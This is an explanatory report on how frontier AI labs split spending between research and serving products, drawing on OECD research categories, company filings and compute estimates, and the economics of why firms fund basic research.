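# Does fundamental AI research funding matter when companies shift toward deploying existing models?

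## What is fundamental AI research, and who pays for it?

Fundamental AI research, also called basic or exploratory research, is work that seeks new understanding of AI systems or new methods for building them, with uncertain results and no product in mind. Product work improves, adapts or sells models whose basic method is already known. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), do both, often with the same staff and chips. People who disagree about whether these companies still do "real" research often just draw the line between the two in different places.

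### From experiment to paying customer

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a network of artificial neurons. In practice, it is billions of numbers, called weights, that together turn a piece of text into a prediction of what comes next. To build one, researchers first train many small models, each with some change to the network's design, its data or the training procedure, and keep the changes that help.

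The next step is pretraining, in which the company trains its chosen design at full size on an enormous collection of text, using thousands of chips for weeks or months. The network predicts the next fragment of text, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After many repetitions, the model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it is still a poor assistant.

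Post-training fixes that. Staff train the model further on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a scoring system grades each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behavior more likely. For programming tasks, the score can come from running the code against its tests. Together these steps make up the final training run, which produces the released model and is distinct from the experiments before it.

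The company then tests the model for ability and safety and releases it, either in an app or through an interface that other firms' software can use. After release, every customer question uses compute (computing power, measured in chips, arithmetic operations or money), because the chips have to run the network again for each fragment of the answer. Running a finished model is called inference. It continues for as long as customers ask questions, and it uses chips that the company also needs for experiments for the next model.

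Fundamental research can happen at any of these stages. A new idea can change how a network learns from text, how it learns from scores, or how much it costs to run once finished, so an outsider can learn little about what kind of work is being done from the stage alone.

### What the statisticians count

Government statisticians have sorted research into types for more than half a century, and the internationally recognized guide for doing so is the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015). The OECD is an organization of mostly wealthy countries that, among other things, tries to make their statistics comparable. To count as research and development (R&D), work must be novel, creative, systematic and uncertain in its outcome, and other people must be able to reproduce or use the results. Copying or reverse-engineering a rival's product doesn't count, however difficult it is, because it isn't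 novel.

Within R&D the OECD distinguishes three types:

- Basic research is experimental or theoretical work that seeks new knowledge of the foundations of phenomena, "without any particular application or use in view".
- Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but mainly for a specific practical aim.
- Experimental development uses existing knowledge, and adds to it, in order to create new products or processes or improve old ones.

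In the OECD's chemistry example, studying a class of polymer-forming reactions under various conditions is basic research. Tuning one of those reactions to yield a polymer with particular properties is applied research, and scaling the tuned process up from the laboratory is experimental development. In computing, the OECD classifies work on the properties of general algorithms for handling large amounts of real-time data as basic research. It classifies a study of how spammers operate, done to reduce spam, as applied research.

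The expected use of the results determines the type of research. It also helps to ask how soon anyone could apply the results, and in how many fields. The OECD uses the term "oriented basic research" for work that has a direction but no specific use. Some research on saving energy belongs in this category, as does much of what AI companies describe as fundamental, because both are meant to be useful but have no planned product.

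The OECD acknowledges that a clear separation of the three types "rarely exists" inside the organizations that do the work, and that the same people may do all three. The types also don't form a sequence, since development work can raise questions for basic research, and basic research can lead directly to a product.

In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), the political scientist Donald Stokes argued that it was a mistake to treat basic and applied science as opposites. He traced that view to Vannevar Bush, whose 1945 report *Science, the Endless Frontier* shaped American science policy after the war. Stokes instead asked separately whether research seeks fundamental understanding and whether considerations of use inspire it. The answer to both can be yes. The Sceptical Chymist's *Speaking Frankly* gives his examples of researchers with only one of these aims, the physicist Niels Bohr for understanding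 and the inventor Thomas Edison for use. His model of the combination was Louis Pasteur, whose practical studies also laid the foundations of microbiology. The transistor fits the same pattern. *Pasteur's quadrant*, an essay named after the book, describes the research behind it as moving rapidly back and forth between basic and applied.

*Learning sciences research and Pasteur’s quadrant* points out that Stokes never ranked Pasteur's kind of work above Bohr's or Edison's, and never recommended that governments favor it. A company may have good reasons to close its Bohr-like group and keep its Pasteur-like one, but Stokes's work doesn't provide them.

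### Four cases from AI

In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the network architecture behind nearly all current language models, and tested it mainly on machine translation. The work looks like applied research if judged by its expected use, which was better translation, but it looks far more fundamental if judged by its breadth, because the same design went on to work for images, computer code and protein structures. The OECD advises classifying a project by its *expected* results, so later success does not turn it into basic research. That is sensible for a survey but awkward for deciding which research deserves funding, because the label reflects what people hoped for, which may have little to do with the work's eventual value.

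A scaling experiment is harder to place. Researchers train a series of models that differ in size, in the amount of training data, or in both, and measure the prediction error of each. In published experiments of this kind the error has fallen along a smooth curve, roughly

error = E + a × C^(−b)

where C is the compute used for training, E is a floor that extra compute does not remove, and a and b are constants that the researchers fit to their measurements. If b is 0.05, doubling the compute shrinks the removable part of the error by a little over 3%. Looking for such a regularity is basic research in almost the textbook sense, an attempt to find a law. But a company can use the same curve to decide how large its next commercial model should be, and then the experiment is a step in developing a product. The training runs, the chips and the measurements are identical in both cases.

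Work on a product can produce a general method. Suppose a company uses a known reinforcement learning method to train its model on programming tasks with automatic tests, then sells a better coding assistant. This is experimental development at most, and it may not count as R&D at all, since the OECD excludes software customization that adds no significant knowledge. But if training keeps breaking down on long tasks and the engineers invent a new algorithm to stabilize it, that work does count as R&D, because more efficient algorithms based on new techniques qualify. The new algorithm might work just as well for models that do mathematics or control robots.

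Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained network computes internally, for instance which groups of neurons respond to which ideas. It is the closest of the four cases to natural science, because researchers study an object whose inner workings nobody designed by hand. Much of it also has a practical purpose, such as detecting when a model is deceiving its users. The OECD would therefore class it as oriented basic research, and Stokes would group it with Pasteur's work. It becomes development when a team uses the findings to build a monitor for a particular commercial model.

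### Why company accounts do not settle it

In each of these cases, the label depends on what someone intended to do with the results, which accountants do not record. US accounting rules require companies to report their total spending on research and development, but not to break it down by type.

In October 2026, Anthropic filed an S-1, the disclosure document a company must submit before selling shares to the public in the United States. It reported compute and infrastructure as a single expense, $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) adds that the company divided its compute bill between R&D, which took most of it, and serving customers, which took an estimated share of less than a third.

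That division separates building models from running them, but it cannot separate fundamental research from product work. A commercial model's final training run, a round of reinforcement learning for a coding tool and an interpretability experiment all count as model development. OpenAI's figures have the same limitation. About $19 billion of its $34 billion of spending in 2025 went to R&D, again reported as one sum, according to *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* by the Chinese financial news service 财联社 (2026). A company could close all its exploratory groups and still report a rise in R&D if it spent more than the savings on larger training runs.

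Better bookkeeping would help somewhat. The OECD recommends classifying research project by project, and a lab could in principle label each computing job that way. But the OECD also warns that funders of very large projects, such as those in aerospace, often cannot separate R&D from other spending. A scaling experiment would also still need two labels. Outsiders have to rely on indirect signs, such as which groups a company closes, what it publishes, and whom it hires.

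### The payers and what they want back

According to the OECD, basic research usually takes place in universities and to some extent in government laboratories, though businesses may also do some. In AI, an unusually large share of research happens inside companies. Google and Meta can pay for theirs with profits from older businesses, mainly advertising. In return, they want better products and some protection against a newcomer with a better idea.

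Younger labs have relied on investors. Anthropic has raised about $141 billion, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Investors expect their shares to rise in value, and they look for early evidence that they will. According to Tully (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, the big concern for Anthropic is whether revenue can far outpace spending on compute. The company publishes a ratio of the two, which was about 2 in the second quarter of 2026. Speculative research does badly on this measure because its cost appears immediately, while the revenue may come years later or go to a competitor.

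Still, investors do not always discourage research. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's core plan as having AI systems help build their successors, and believes the company expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. Someone who buys shares because of that plan is paying for research, though for research with a specific purpose. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a type of company with legal duties beyond profit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that it must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct affects and with its stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. This allows for research that earns nothing, but does not specify how much.

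Governments fund fundamental AI research through university grants, national laboratories and defense agencies. They hope for trained researchers, economic growth, military strength and knowledge that anyone can use. Economists call it a spillover when a discovery benefits people or firms that did not pay for it. A company that funds research may see spillovers as a loss, but they are a large part of why governments fund it.

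Charitable foundations and individual donors don't expect a financial return, so they can support subjects with little commercial appeal, such as some kinds of safety research. But their budgets are small compared with those of the companies. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. It became a public benefit corporation at the end of 2025, and by mid-2026 both it and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public.

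Any of these payers can lose patience, and in the past several have done so at about the same time. A period when funding for AI research and interest in it fall sharply is called an AI winter. People usually count two, from about 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to about 2000.

People often combine three questions when they ask whether it matters that companies shift toward deploying the models they already have. The first is whether funding for fundamental research affects the pace of AI progress, or whether progress would be about as fast with more chips and steady refinement of known methods. The second is whether the funding affects the direction of progress, meaning which methods and problems anyone tries at all. The third is whether it affects how well the companies that pay for it do, or whether a lab can stop exploring, save the money and read what its rivals publish.

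## How do leading AI companies split their spending between research and serving products?

No frontier lab publishes what it spends on fundamental research, so outsiders have to start with a cruder measure, the split between research compute (everything used to develop models) and inference compute (which mostly serves customers). They have rough numbers for OpenAI and Anthropic, firmer ones for two smaller Chinese companies, and almost none for Google and Meta. The best of these numbers suggest that research got a smaller share of OpenAI's compute in 2025 than in 2024, even though OpenAI spent much more on it.

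The audited accounts are more reliable than the investor documents and estimates because outside accountants have checked them, though OpenAI's became public only through a leak. Investor documents can contain forecasts, and estimates also depend on analysts' assumptions.

### OpenAI in 2024

The most detailed estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the computing power and money behind AI models. Epoch AI started from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. According to those reports, OpenAI's compute spending for the year was $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research, with the research sum amortized over "multiple years".

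Amortizing a cost spreads it over several years in the accounts, so a $1 billion charge in 2024 can represent a larger purchase. Epoch AI assumed a two-year period, which implies that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. Adding the $3 billion for training gives $5 billion. Epoch AI combined the two figures because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company distinguishes training from research.

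The two-year assumption makes little difference. Without any spreading, the total would be $4 billion, and research compute would be 69% of OpenAI's compute spending. With spreading over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share 77%. The share in Epoch AI's version is 74%.

Epoch AI then estimated how much of the $5 billion went to final training runs. It worked model by model, and counted models released from the end of March 2024 to the end of March 2025, since a model usually comes out some months after the company has paid to train it. The biggest was GPT-4.5. Epoch AI put its training at 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The cost follows by multiplication:

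cost = chips × days × 24 × price per chip-hour

Values near the middle of each range (63,000 chips, 122 days, $2.12 per chip-hour) give a cost of about $390 million. The cost would be about $130 million with all three values at the bottom of their ranges and about $1.2 billion with all three at the top. For OpenAI's other models, such as GPT-4o and the video generator Sora Turbo, Epoch AI estimated the number of arithmetic operations in training and converted that into dollars. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in a follow-up for Epoch AI, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, that the final runs together cost about $500 million, roughly a tenth of spending on research compute.

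Epoch AI warns against relying completely on the investor documents, which included projections for the last quarter of 2024. OpenAI's audited accounts provide a better check. The journalist Ed Zitron published figures from them in June 2026, which the Financial Times verified. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports that OpenAI's 2024 expenses included $7.81 billion for research and development (R&D) and $2.65 billion for cost of revenue, the direct cost of providing what a company sells. Both categories cover more than compute; R&D, for example, includes researchers' pay. Epoch AI's estimates of $5 billion and $1.8 billion fit within these totals and leave plausible amounts for other expenses. The audited figures could easily have contradicted the estimates, so their consistency offers some support, though not confirmation.

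The $1.8 billion probably leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models for its own products, such as Copilot. Microsoft licensed the models, and Epoch AI presumes that Microsoft paid for the chips. So the total cost of serving OpenAI's models was probably higher than what OpenAI itself spent.

### Two companies that had to disclose

The one-tenth figure might have been a quirk of one company in one year. Denain and Wu were able to test this because two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to report their research compute beforehand. Both companies also publish most of their models, so outsiders can estimate what the final runs cost:

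cost = operations ÷ (peak chip speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that training achieves. At 25% utilization, a training run of 10^25 operations on chips that can do 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second needs about 11 million chip-hours, which would cost $22 million at $2 an hour. Since nobody outside the companies knows the true utilization or price, Denain and Wu drew values from plausible ranges 50,000 times and looked at the spread of results.

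They found that final training runs took 22.6% of research compute at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in the period and Z.ai spent $216 million, while OpenAI spent more than twenty times as much as either.

The MiniMax percentage is the least certain of the three. Much of it depends on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to 12.2%, close to Z.ai's, but Denain and Wu note that this is too low because the total still includes MiniMax's experiments for Hailuo. It is also unclear which months the spending covers. Denain and Wu treat the $141 million as spending for the twelve months up to September 2025, while a separate breakdown by Epoch AI lists $142 million for only the last nine of those months. If the nine-month figure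 is right, the twelve-month total was probably larger and the share going to final runs smaller.

All three percentages measure spending rather than computation. Chips sit idle between experiments and some jobs fail, whereas engineers work hard to keep chips busy during a final training run. Final runs therefore make up a larger share of computation than of spending.

Denain and Wu also looked for evidence that companies behind the frontier can skip experiments by learning from the leaders what works. If so, these companies should spend a larger share of their money on final runs than the leaders do. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu drew no firm conclusion from only three companies.

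The same listing documents show that research's share of spending depends heavily on the number of customers. In the first half of 2025, Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute and $9 million on inference, by Epoch AI's count, so research made up 95% of the two combined. Z.ai had revenue of only $27 million, so it had few customers to serve. MiniMax, with revenue of $53 million over nine months, spent $142 million on research compute and $38 million on inference, or 79% on research. A company that grows from almost no customers to millions will see its research share fall even if it doesn't cut research.

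### OpenAI in 2025: a smaller share of a larger bill

OpenAI did find more customers. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the estimate for 2025 is that the company divided its compute roughly evenly between research and inference. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. These two statements are enough to work out an amount for research:

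- Total compute in 2025: $50 billion ÷ 3 = about $16.7 billion.
- Research compute in 2025: half of that, or about $8.3 billion.
- Research compute in 2024: about $5 billion of $6.8 billion, or 74%.

Spending on research compute grew by about two thirds, but its share fell from 74% to 50%. Spending on inference more than quadrupled, from $1.8 billion to about $8.3 billion.

All the inputs are round numbers, but the conclusion that research compute grew would hold even if they were off by a lot. If the 2026 budget is really 3.5 times the 2025 one, research compute in 2025 was about $7.1 billion, still well above $5 billion. With a $16.7 billion budget, research compute would have fallen below $5 billion only if its share had dropped below 30%.

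The leaked accounts match the calculation's total but not its split. Zitron reported that OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft, its main supplier of compute, were $17.2 billion in 2025. OpenAI booked $10.59 billion of this as research and development, which Zitron thinks most likely means training, and $6.05 billion as cost of revenue, so research made up 64% of the two combined. Epoch AI's even split may be wrong, or OpenAI may have bought a larger share of its inference than of its research compute from other suppliers. The payments may also include things other than compute. If the Microsoft figures are the better guide, research compute roughly doubled from 2024 to 2025, and its share fell by about ten percentage points rather than twenty-four.

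OpenAI's full accounts point to another change. Its expenses were as follows:

| Expense | 2024 | 2025 | Share of total, 2024 | Share of total, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion | 63% | 56% |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.5 billion | 21% | 22% |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion | 9% | 17% |
| General and administrative | $0.91 billion | $1.57 billion | 7% | 5% |

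TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) attributes the rise in cost of revenue to inference, which is probably right. But cost of revenue rose by only about one percentage point as a share of total spending from the year before, while sales and marketing rose by eight. In these accounts, nearly all of the share that research lost went to sales and marketing rather than to serving products.

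Dollar figures may also understate the growth in computing power for OpenAI's researchers, because newer chips do more work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 386,000 H100 chips at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later. Applying research's spending shares of 74% and 50% to those totals gives the equivalent of about 284,000 chips for research in 2024 and 872,000 in 2025, about three times as many. The comparison is rough because the shares cover a whole year's spending, while the chip counts are for a single day.

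OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion in 2026, but there is no public breakdown of how much will go to research and how much to serving products. If it does spend that much, research could fall to a sixth of the total and still receive as much money as in 2025.

### Anthropic

For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI again relied on press reports, this time from The Information, which reported that the company spent $4.1 billion on training models and had a gross margin of 40%. That margin means 60% of its $4.5 billion revenue, or $2.7 billion, went to the direct costs of providing the service, which Epoch AI counts as inference compute. On these figures, research accounted for about 60% of the $6.8 billion total spent on compute. Epoch AI describes its Anthropic figures as "somewhat speculative", partly because it cannot see how the company defined training spending or gross margin.

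The $6.8 billion total for 2025 can be checked against Anthropic's share prospectus. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that analyzes private companies, puts compute and infrastructure expense at $4.381 billion for the first nine months of the year. EconoTimes reported that $2.334 billion of that fell in the first half, which leaves about $2.05 billion for the third quarter. Reaching $6.8 billion would take a fourth quarter of about $2.4 billion, which is plausible given how fast this expense was rising.

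The prospectus contains audited annual accounts up to 2025 and unaudited results for the first nine months of 2026, as Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, explain. Over those nine months Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion and compute and infrastructure expense of $18.8 billion. The quarters differed a good deal:

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating result |
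|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | about $3.4 billion | $1.40 | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | about $5.6 billion | $2.08 | +$0.97 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | −$0.57 billion |

In early 2025, Anthropic earned only about 40 cents for each dollar it spent on compute, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026). The ratio then improved because revenue grew faster than compute costs. *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”* (Parekh, 2026) calculates that revenue grew by 1,368% between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while compute costs grew by 300%. The ratio fell back in the third quarter, mainly because Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute at higher prices.

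Both Lorica and Sacra note that the compute figure includes developing new models, so the ratio does not measure the profitability of serving customers alone. A company could improve the ratio by making inference cheaper, raising prices, or canceling experiments, and an investor who saw only the ratio could not tell which had happened.

Downing estimated that less than a third of Anthropic's compute went to serving customers. If that held in the first half of 2026, serving customers cost under $3 billion, or less than 19 cents per dollar of revenue. Press reports for 2025 imply 60 cents. Such a large drop within about a year calls for caution, since the 2025 figure may include costs other than compute. But if both numbers are even roughly right, inference's share of Anthropic's compute fell while the business was growing very quickly, the opposite of what happened at OpenAI. Whether commercial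 success reduces research's share of spending depends on how much customers pay for each unit of compute they use.

### Google, Meta and the overall picture

Google and Meta are harder to study because their AI labs are part of much larger companies. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind used the equivalent of 1.58 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of about 1 million to 2.5 million. Its middle estimate for Meta's lab is 996,000, with a range of about 600,000 to 1.6 million. The ranges are wide because outsiders don't know how each parent company divides its chips among its lab, its other AI products and, at Google especially, customers who rent computing power. Because the totals are so uncertain, Epoch AI doesn't estimate how either lab splits its computing power between research and inference.

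That leaves the following figures for research and inference compute:

| Company and period | Research compute | Inference compute | Research share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | Estimate from leaked investor documents |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8.3 billion | about $8.3 billion | 50% | Estimate from reported figures |
| OpenAI, 2025, payments to Microsoft only | $10.59 billion | $6.05 billion | 64% | Leaked audited accounts |
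| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | Estimate from press reports |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | Listing documents |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | Listing documents |

Research takes at least half of spending in every row. On these figures, the leading companies had not become businesses that mainly run finished models by the end of 2025.

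### Why none of this measures fundamental research

Final training runs take only about 10% to 20% of research compute, and some of the rest goes to exploration. Denain and Wu say that OpenAI's other $4.5 billion in research compute in 2024 paid for basic research as well as scaling experiments, synthetic data and other development work, but nobody outside the company can say how much went to basic research.

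Much of the remainder could be routine. Before an expensive final run, engineers do cheaper "derisking" runs that test parts of the plan to catch faults early. Most of that is product work, because the method is known and the engineers are checking whether it will work this time. Synthetic data is text or other material that an existing model generates for training the next one. Inventing a better way to produce it may well be fundamental research, but producing a few trillion words with last year's method is closer to manufacturing. An unreleased model may have been a bold experiment that taught the company something, or a product that wasn't good enough to sell.

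All these activities share one line in the accounts, so the figures give only a very rough idea of how much went to each. OpenAI's fundamental research in 2024 could have used almost no compute or several billion dollars' worth. The following year's increase of about $3.3 billion in research compute could have gone entirely to exploration or entirely to rehearsals and data.

Compute is also a poor measure of exploratory work because testing a new idea can take little of it. Google's researchers trained the largest version of the original transformer in three and a half days on eight chips. The main cost of such work is staff. OpenAI's accounts include about $8.6 billion of R&D spending in 2025 beyond the payments to Microsoft, but this figure combines salaries with other expenses, including any compute from other suppliers. Epoch AI could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other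 expenses.

Suppose OpenAI had employed fifty researchers on speculative projects in 2025, at $2 million each including their share of the chips. Closing the group would have saved $100 million, about half a percent of the company's R&D spending. Because that spending more than doubled in a year, nobody could detect the cut from the total, even if no one else at the company was working on the group's problem.

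### What companies would have to disclose

Strauss and O'Reilly want the US Securities and Exchange Commission to require more disclosure from AI companies. They compare AI companies to oil and gas producers, which must report how much they produce, the average price they receive and their average production cost. An AI company would similarly report how many tokens it processes for customers, along with its revenue and cost per token. A token is a small piece of text or other data, and Anthropic bills most of its usage-based sales by the token. Strauss and O'Reilly also want companies to disclose how much of their contracted computing capacity has arrived and is in use.

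This would largely settle the split between research and inference. Multiplying the number of tokens processed for customers by the cost per token gives the cost of serving them, and most of the remaining compute bill is development. For the results to be comparable, the companies would need a common definition of a token, which Strauss and O'Reilly also ask for. The cost per token would have to exclude training, or the calculation would be circular.

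Outsiders can't learn anything about fundamental research, though, unless development spending is divided by purpose. It could be split into three parts, each covering both compute and pay: final runs of released models; experiments, data and trial runs for models the company plans to release; and work with no planned release. The third part would come closest to this report's definition of fundamental research. Companies already have to allocate scarce chips among their teams, so many of the necessary records probably exist. Staff could label their chip requests by purpose, and an auditor could check a sample.

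Some cases, such as scaling experiments, would stay ambiguous, and a company that wanted to look scientific could count too much of its work as exploratory. This would matter less if the company kept the same rule every year, because consistency is more important than a perfect boundary for tracking whether exploratory work is shrinking. Secrecy is a more serious obstacle, since a sudden jump in spending on unplanned work might tip off competitors that a lab has found something. Publishing the figure a year or two late would reduce that risk.

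No regulator seems close to asking AI companies to disclose what kind of research they do. Strauss and O'Reilly expect Anthropic's filing to set a precedent for the other AI labs preparing to go public, but even their list of missing items doesn't include this.

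## Why would a company pay for research that its rivals can use?

Long before AI labs existed, economists expected companies to spend less on fundamental research than would be worthwhile for society as a whole. Richard Nelson made the argument in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), and Kenneth Arrow gave a fuller version in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). A company that turns down a research project may still be making a sensible decision for itself.

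### The underinvestment argument

Arrow started from the idea that research produces information. Nobody can know beforehand exactly what a project will find, so research is always risky. Companies can insure themselves against fire, but insuring a research project against failure would give the team less reason to succeed. The closest substitute Arrow could find was a large corporation that runs many projects, each small compared with the corporation's revenue, so that gains from the successful ones cover losses on the rest.

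Information also costs little to copy. A company that sells a discovery to one customer may have created a competitor, since the customer can reproduce it. Agreeing on a price is hard too, because the buyer can't judge what the discovery is worth without learning it, and after learning it has no need to pay. Patents help only in part, because using a discovery tends to reveal it, and employees take what they know to their next employer.

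Arrow thought these problems were worst for basic research, because its results mainly serve as inputs to other research. He imagined someone discovering that a certain metal resists heat. Manufacturers who use the metal for its heat resistance might pay for the knowledge. But the discovery could also prompt a scientist to test chemically related metals, and no workable patent system could charge everyone who used the knowledge this way.

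Suppose a project costs $100 million and has a one in ten chance of success, and success would be worth $3 billion to the whole industry. Its expected value is $300 million, three times its cost. But a company that considers only its own returns will fund the project only if

chance of success × value to the industry × share captured > cost

Suppose a research project costs $100 million and has an expected value of $300 million, so a company must capture a third of that value to break even. A company that expects to capture 20% has an expected return of $60 million and declines, while one that expects to capture half has an expected return of $150 million and goes ahead.

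That share rises quickly as research becomes more speculative. It is two thirds if the chance of success is one in twenty, and 100% if the chance is one in thirty. Delay also raises the share. If the chance of success is still one in ten but the $3 billion arrives after ten years, a company that discounts future income by 10% a year needs to capture about 86%.

Risk alone is a smaller obstacle for a big company. Ten independent projects with these odds would all fail about 35% of the time, but fifty would all fail only about 0.5% of the time. Fifty would cost $5 billion, and OpenAI spent $19 billion on R&D in 2025. For the largest labs, then, the argument depends more on copying than on risk, unless all their projects rest on the same idea.

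Arrow also found that a company that already dominates its market has less to gain from an invention than an outsider does. If the invention would raise the company's yearly profit from $1 billion to $1.5 billion, it gains only $500 million a year, while an outside inventor who could license it to a competitive industry might earn the full $1.5 billion. By this logic, a start-up should have more reason to explore than a company with a large existing business. But Arrow accepted that the established company may be better able to keep its discoveries to itself, which would give it more reason to explore.

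Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, still agreed with most of what he had written, but thought he and Arrow had not fully understood the problem with treating research as a gamble with known odds. Often nobody imagines a project's eventual result beforehand. At Bell Laboratories, William Shockley's team built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted. Explaining why led Shockley to new theory and a Nobel Prize. No manager could have estimated the odds of that in advance, and a manager defending a research budget today can't honestly supply the "one in ten" from the example either.

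### Being first and keeping quiet

Even so, American businesses funded about $85 billion of basic and applied research in 2017, or 43% of all such research in the country, according to *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2020). Some of that was applied work, which is easier to profit from, but companies are unlikely to spend that much by mistake.

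The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg offered several reasons in a 1990 essay, which AcaWiki summarizes in *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* Established companies can plan far enough ahead to wait for the results. Some basic discoveries come by accident from applied work, so nobody decided to fund them. Taking part in research may also be the best way to keep up with a research community, and it can persuade a government buyer that the company is competent.

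Another possible reward is the chance to use a discovery before anyone else does. Imitators need time to notice that an innovation is valuable, and usually more time to develop their own version, as the economist F. M. Scherer (2015) points out. This can protect the innovator even without a patent. In the example above, suppose the discovery is worth $1 billion a year for three years. The company has it alone at first, then four rivals catch up and all five split the income equally:

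| Time before rivals catch up | Income while alone | Income after that | Share of the $3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $0.25 billion | $0.55 billion | 27% |
| 6 months | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | 33% |
| 12 months | $1 billion | $0.4 billion | 47% |

In this invented example, the company breaks even with a lead of six months, so a difference of a few months can determine whether a project is worth funding.

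Companies can also profit from being first to use other people's discoveries. In *Why Companies Should Prioritize Science*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, the economists Ashish Arora and Sharon Belenzon argue that companies that do their own research have a first-mover advantage in using university science, even though all their competitors can read it. They give drug discovery and AI as examples.

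Secrecy can lengthen the lead. A lab that finds a cheaper way to train models can use the method without publishing or selling it. Arrow doubted this was a good solution, because the discoverer may not be the company best able to exploit the idea, and because information leaks anyway. Secrecy also weakens one of Rosenberg's reasons for doing research, since a lab that never publishes takes less part in the research community and may learn less from it.

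### Research as a way of learning

Copying is not always easy, though. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) used the term for a company's ability to recognize valuable outside knowledge, understand it and apply it commercially. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the company's people already know. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than students who were new to programming.

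If this is right, research gives a company findings of its own and the ability to understand other people's. Leaks then discourage research spending, because rivals can use the company's results, but also encourage it, because the company has more to gain from being able to use theirs. Basic research might be worth paying for even if nearly all the results became public, because it would let the company become a "fast second" when a competitor made a major advance.

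Cohen and Levinthal tested part of this theory on 1,719 business units in 318 American firms. They compared R&D spending from 1975 to 1977 with a survey in which research managers rated how relevant different sciences were to progress in their industry. If companies do research partly to learn, they should do more of it where outside knowledge is harder to absorb. Basic science is generally harder to absorb than applied science because it is less targeted at a company's needs.

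The results fit the prediction. In one estimate, R&D spending as a share of sales was 0.19 percentage points higher for each extra point of a basic science's relevance on a seven-point scale, and 0.08 points lower for each extra point of an applied science's. In chemicals and electrical equipment, companies even spent more on R&D where innovations were harder to protect, the opposite of what the underinvestment argument implies. That finding is less secure because it narrowly missed statistical significance under one of the methods used. The test covered all R&D, so the idea that companies do *basic* research in order to learn remains a conjecture.

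Cohen and Levinthal noticed that a company needs some knowledge of a field to see that the field matters, so one that has let its specialists go may not realize what it is missing. The theory is limited, though, because doing research does not help a company copy new knowledge that outsiders can use without special expertise.

### Why organizations drift toward what already works

Even a company with good reasons to explore may gradually stop. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, distinguished exploration, the search for new possibilities, from exploitation, the refinement and use of what an organization already knows how to do. An organization needs both, but they compete for the same money and people.

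Refining existing methods usually brings results sooner and more reliably than exploring new ones, and it is easier to see which decision produced the result. Exploration often fails, and its benefits may go to a different part of the organization. So managers who learn from experience come to favor refinement, even if nobody opposes exploration. The organization then gets better at refinement, which makes exploration look even worse. It can become so practiced with an inferior method that switching to a better one isn't worthwhile in the short run.

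March studied a related problem by simulating an organization with 50 members and 30 yes-or-no questions about the world. The members started with random beliefs, and the organization's official view started blank. In each round, members adopted some of the official view, and the official view shifted toward the beliefs of members who had more answers right than it did. Eventually everyone agreed and learning stopped, even if some of the shared answers were wrong.

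Across 80 runs of March's model, the organization learned most on average when its official view changed quickly but its members were slow to adopt it. When members conformed quickly, they gave up their unusual beliefs before the organization could learn from the correct ones. Something similar could happen at an AI lab where every new researcher soon adopts the lab's view of what works, although the model is far too simple to show how much this would matter.

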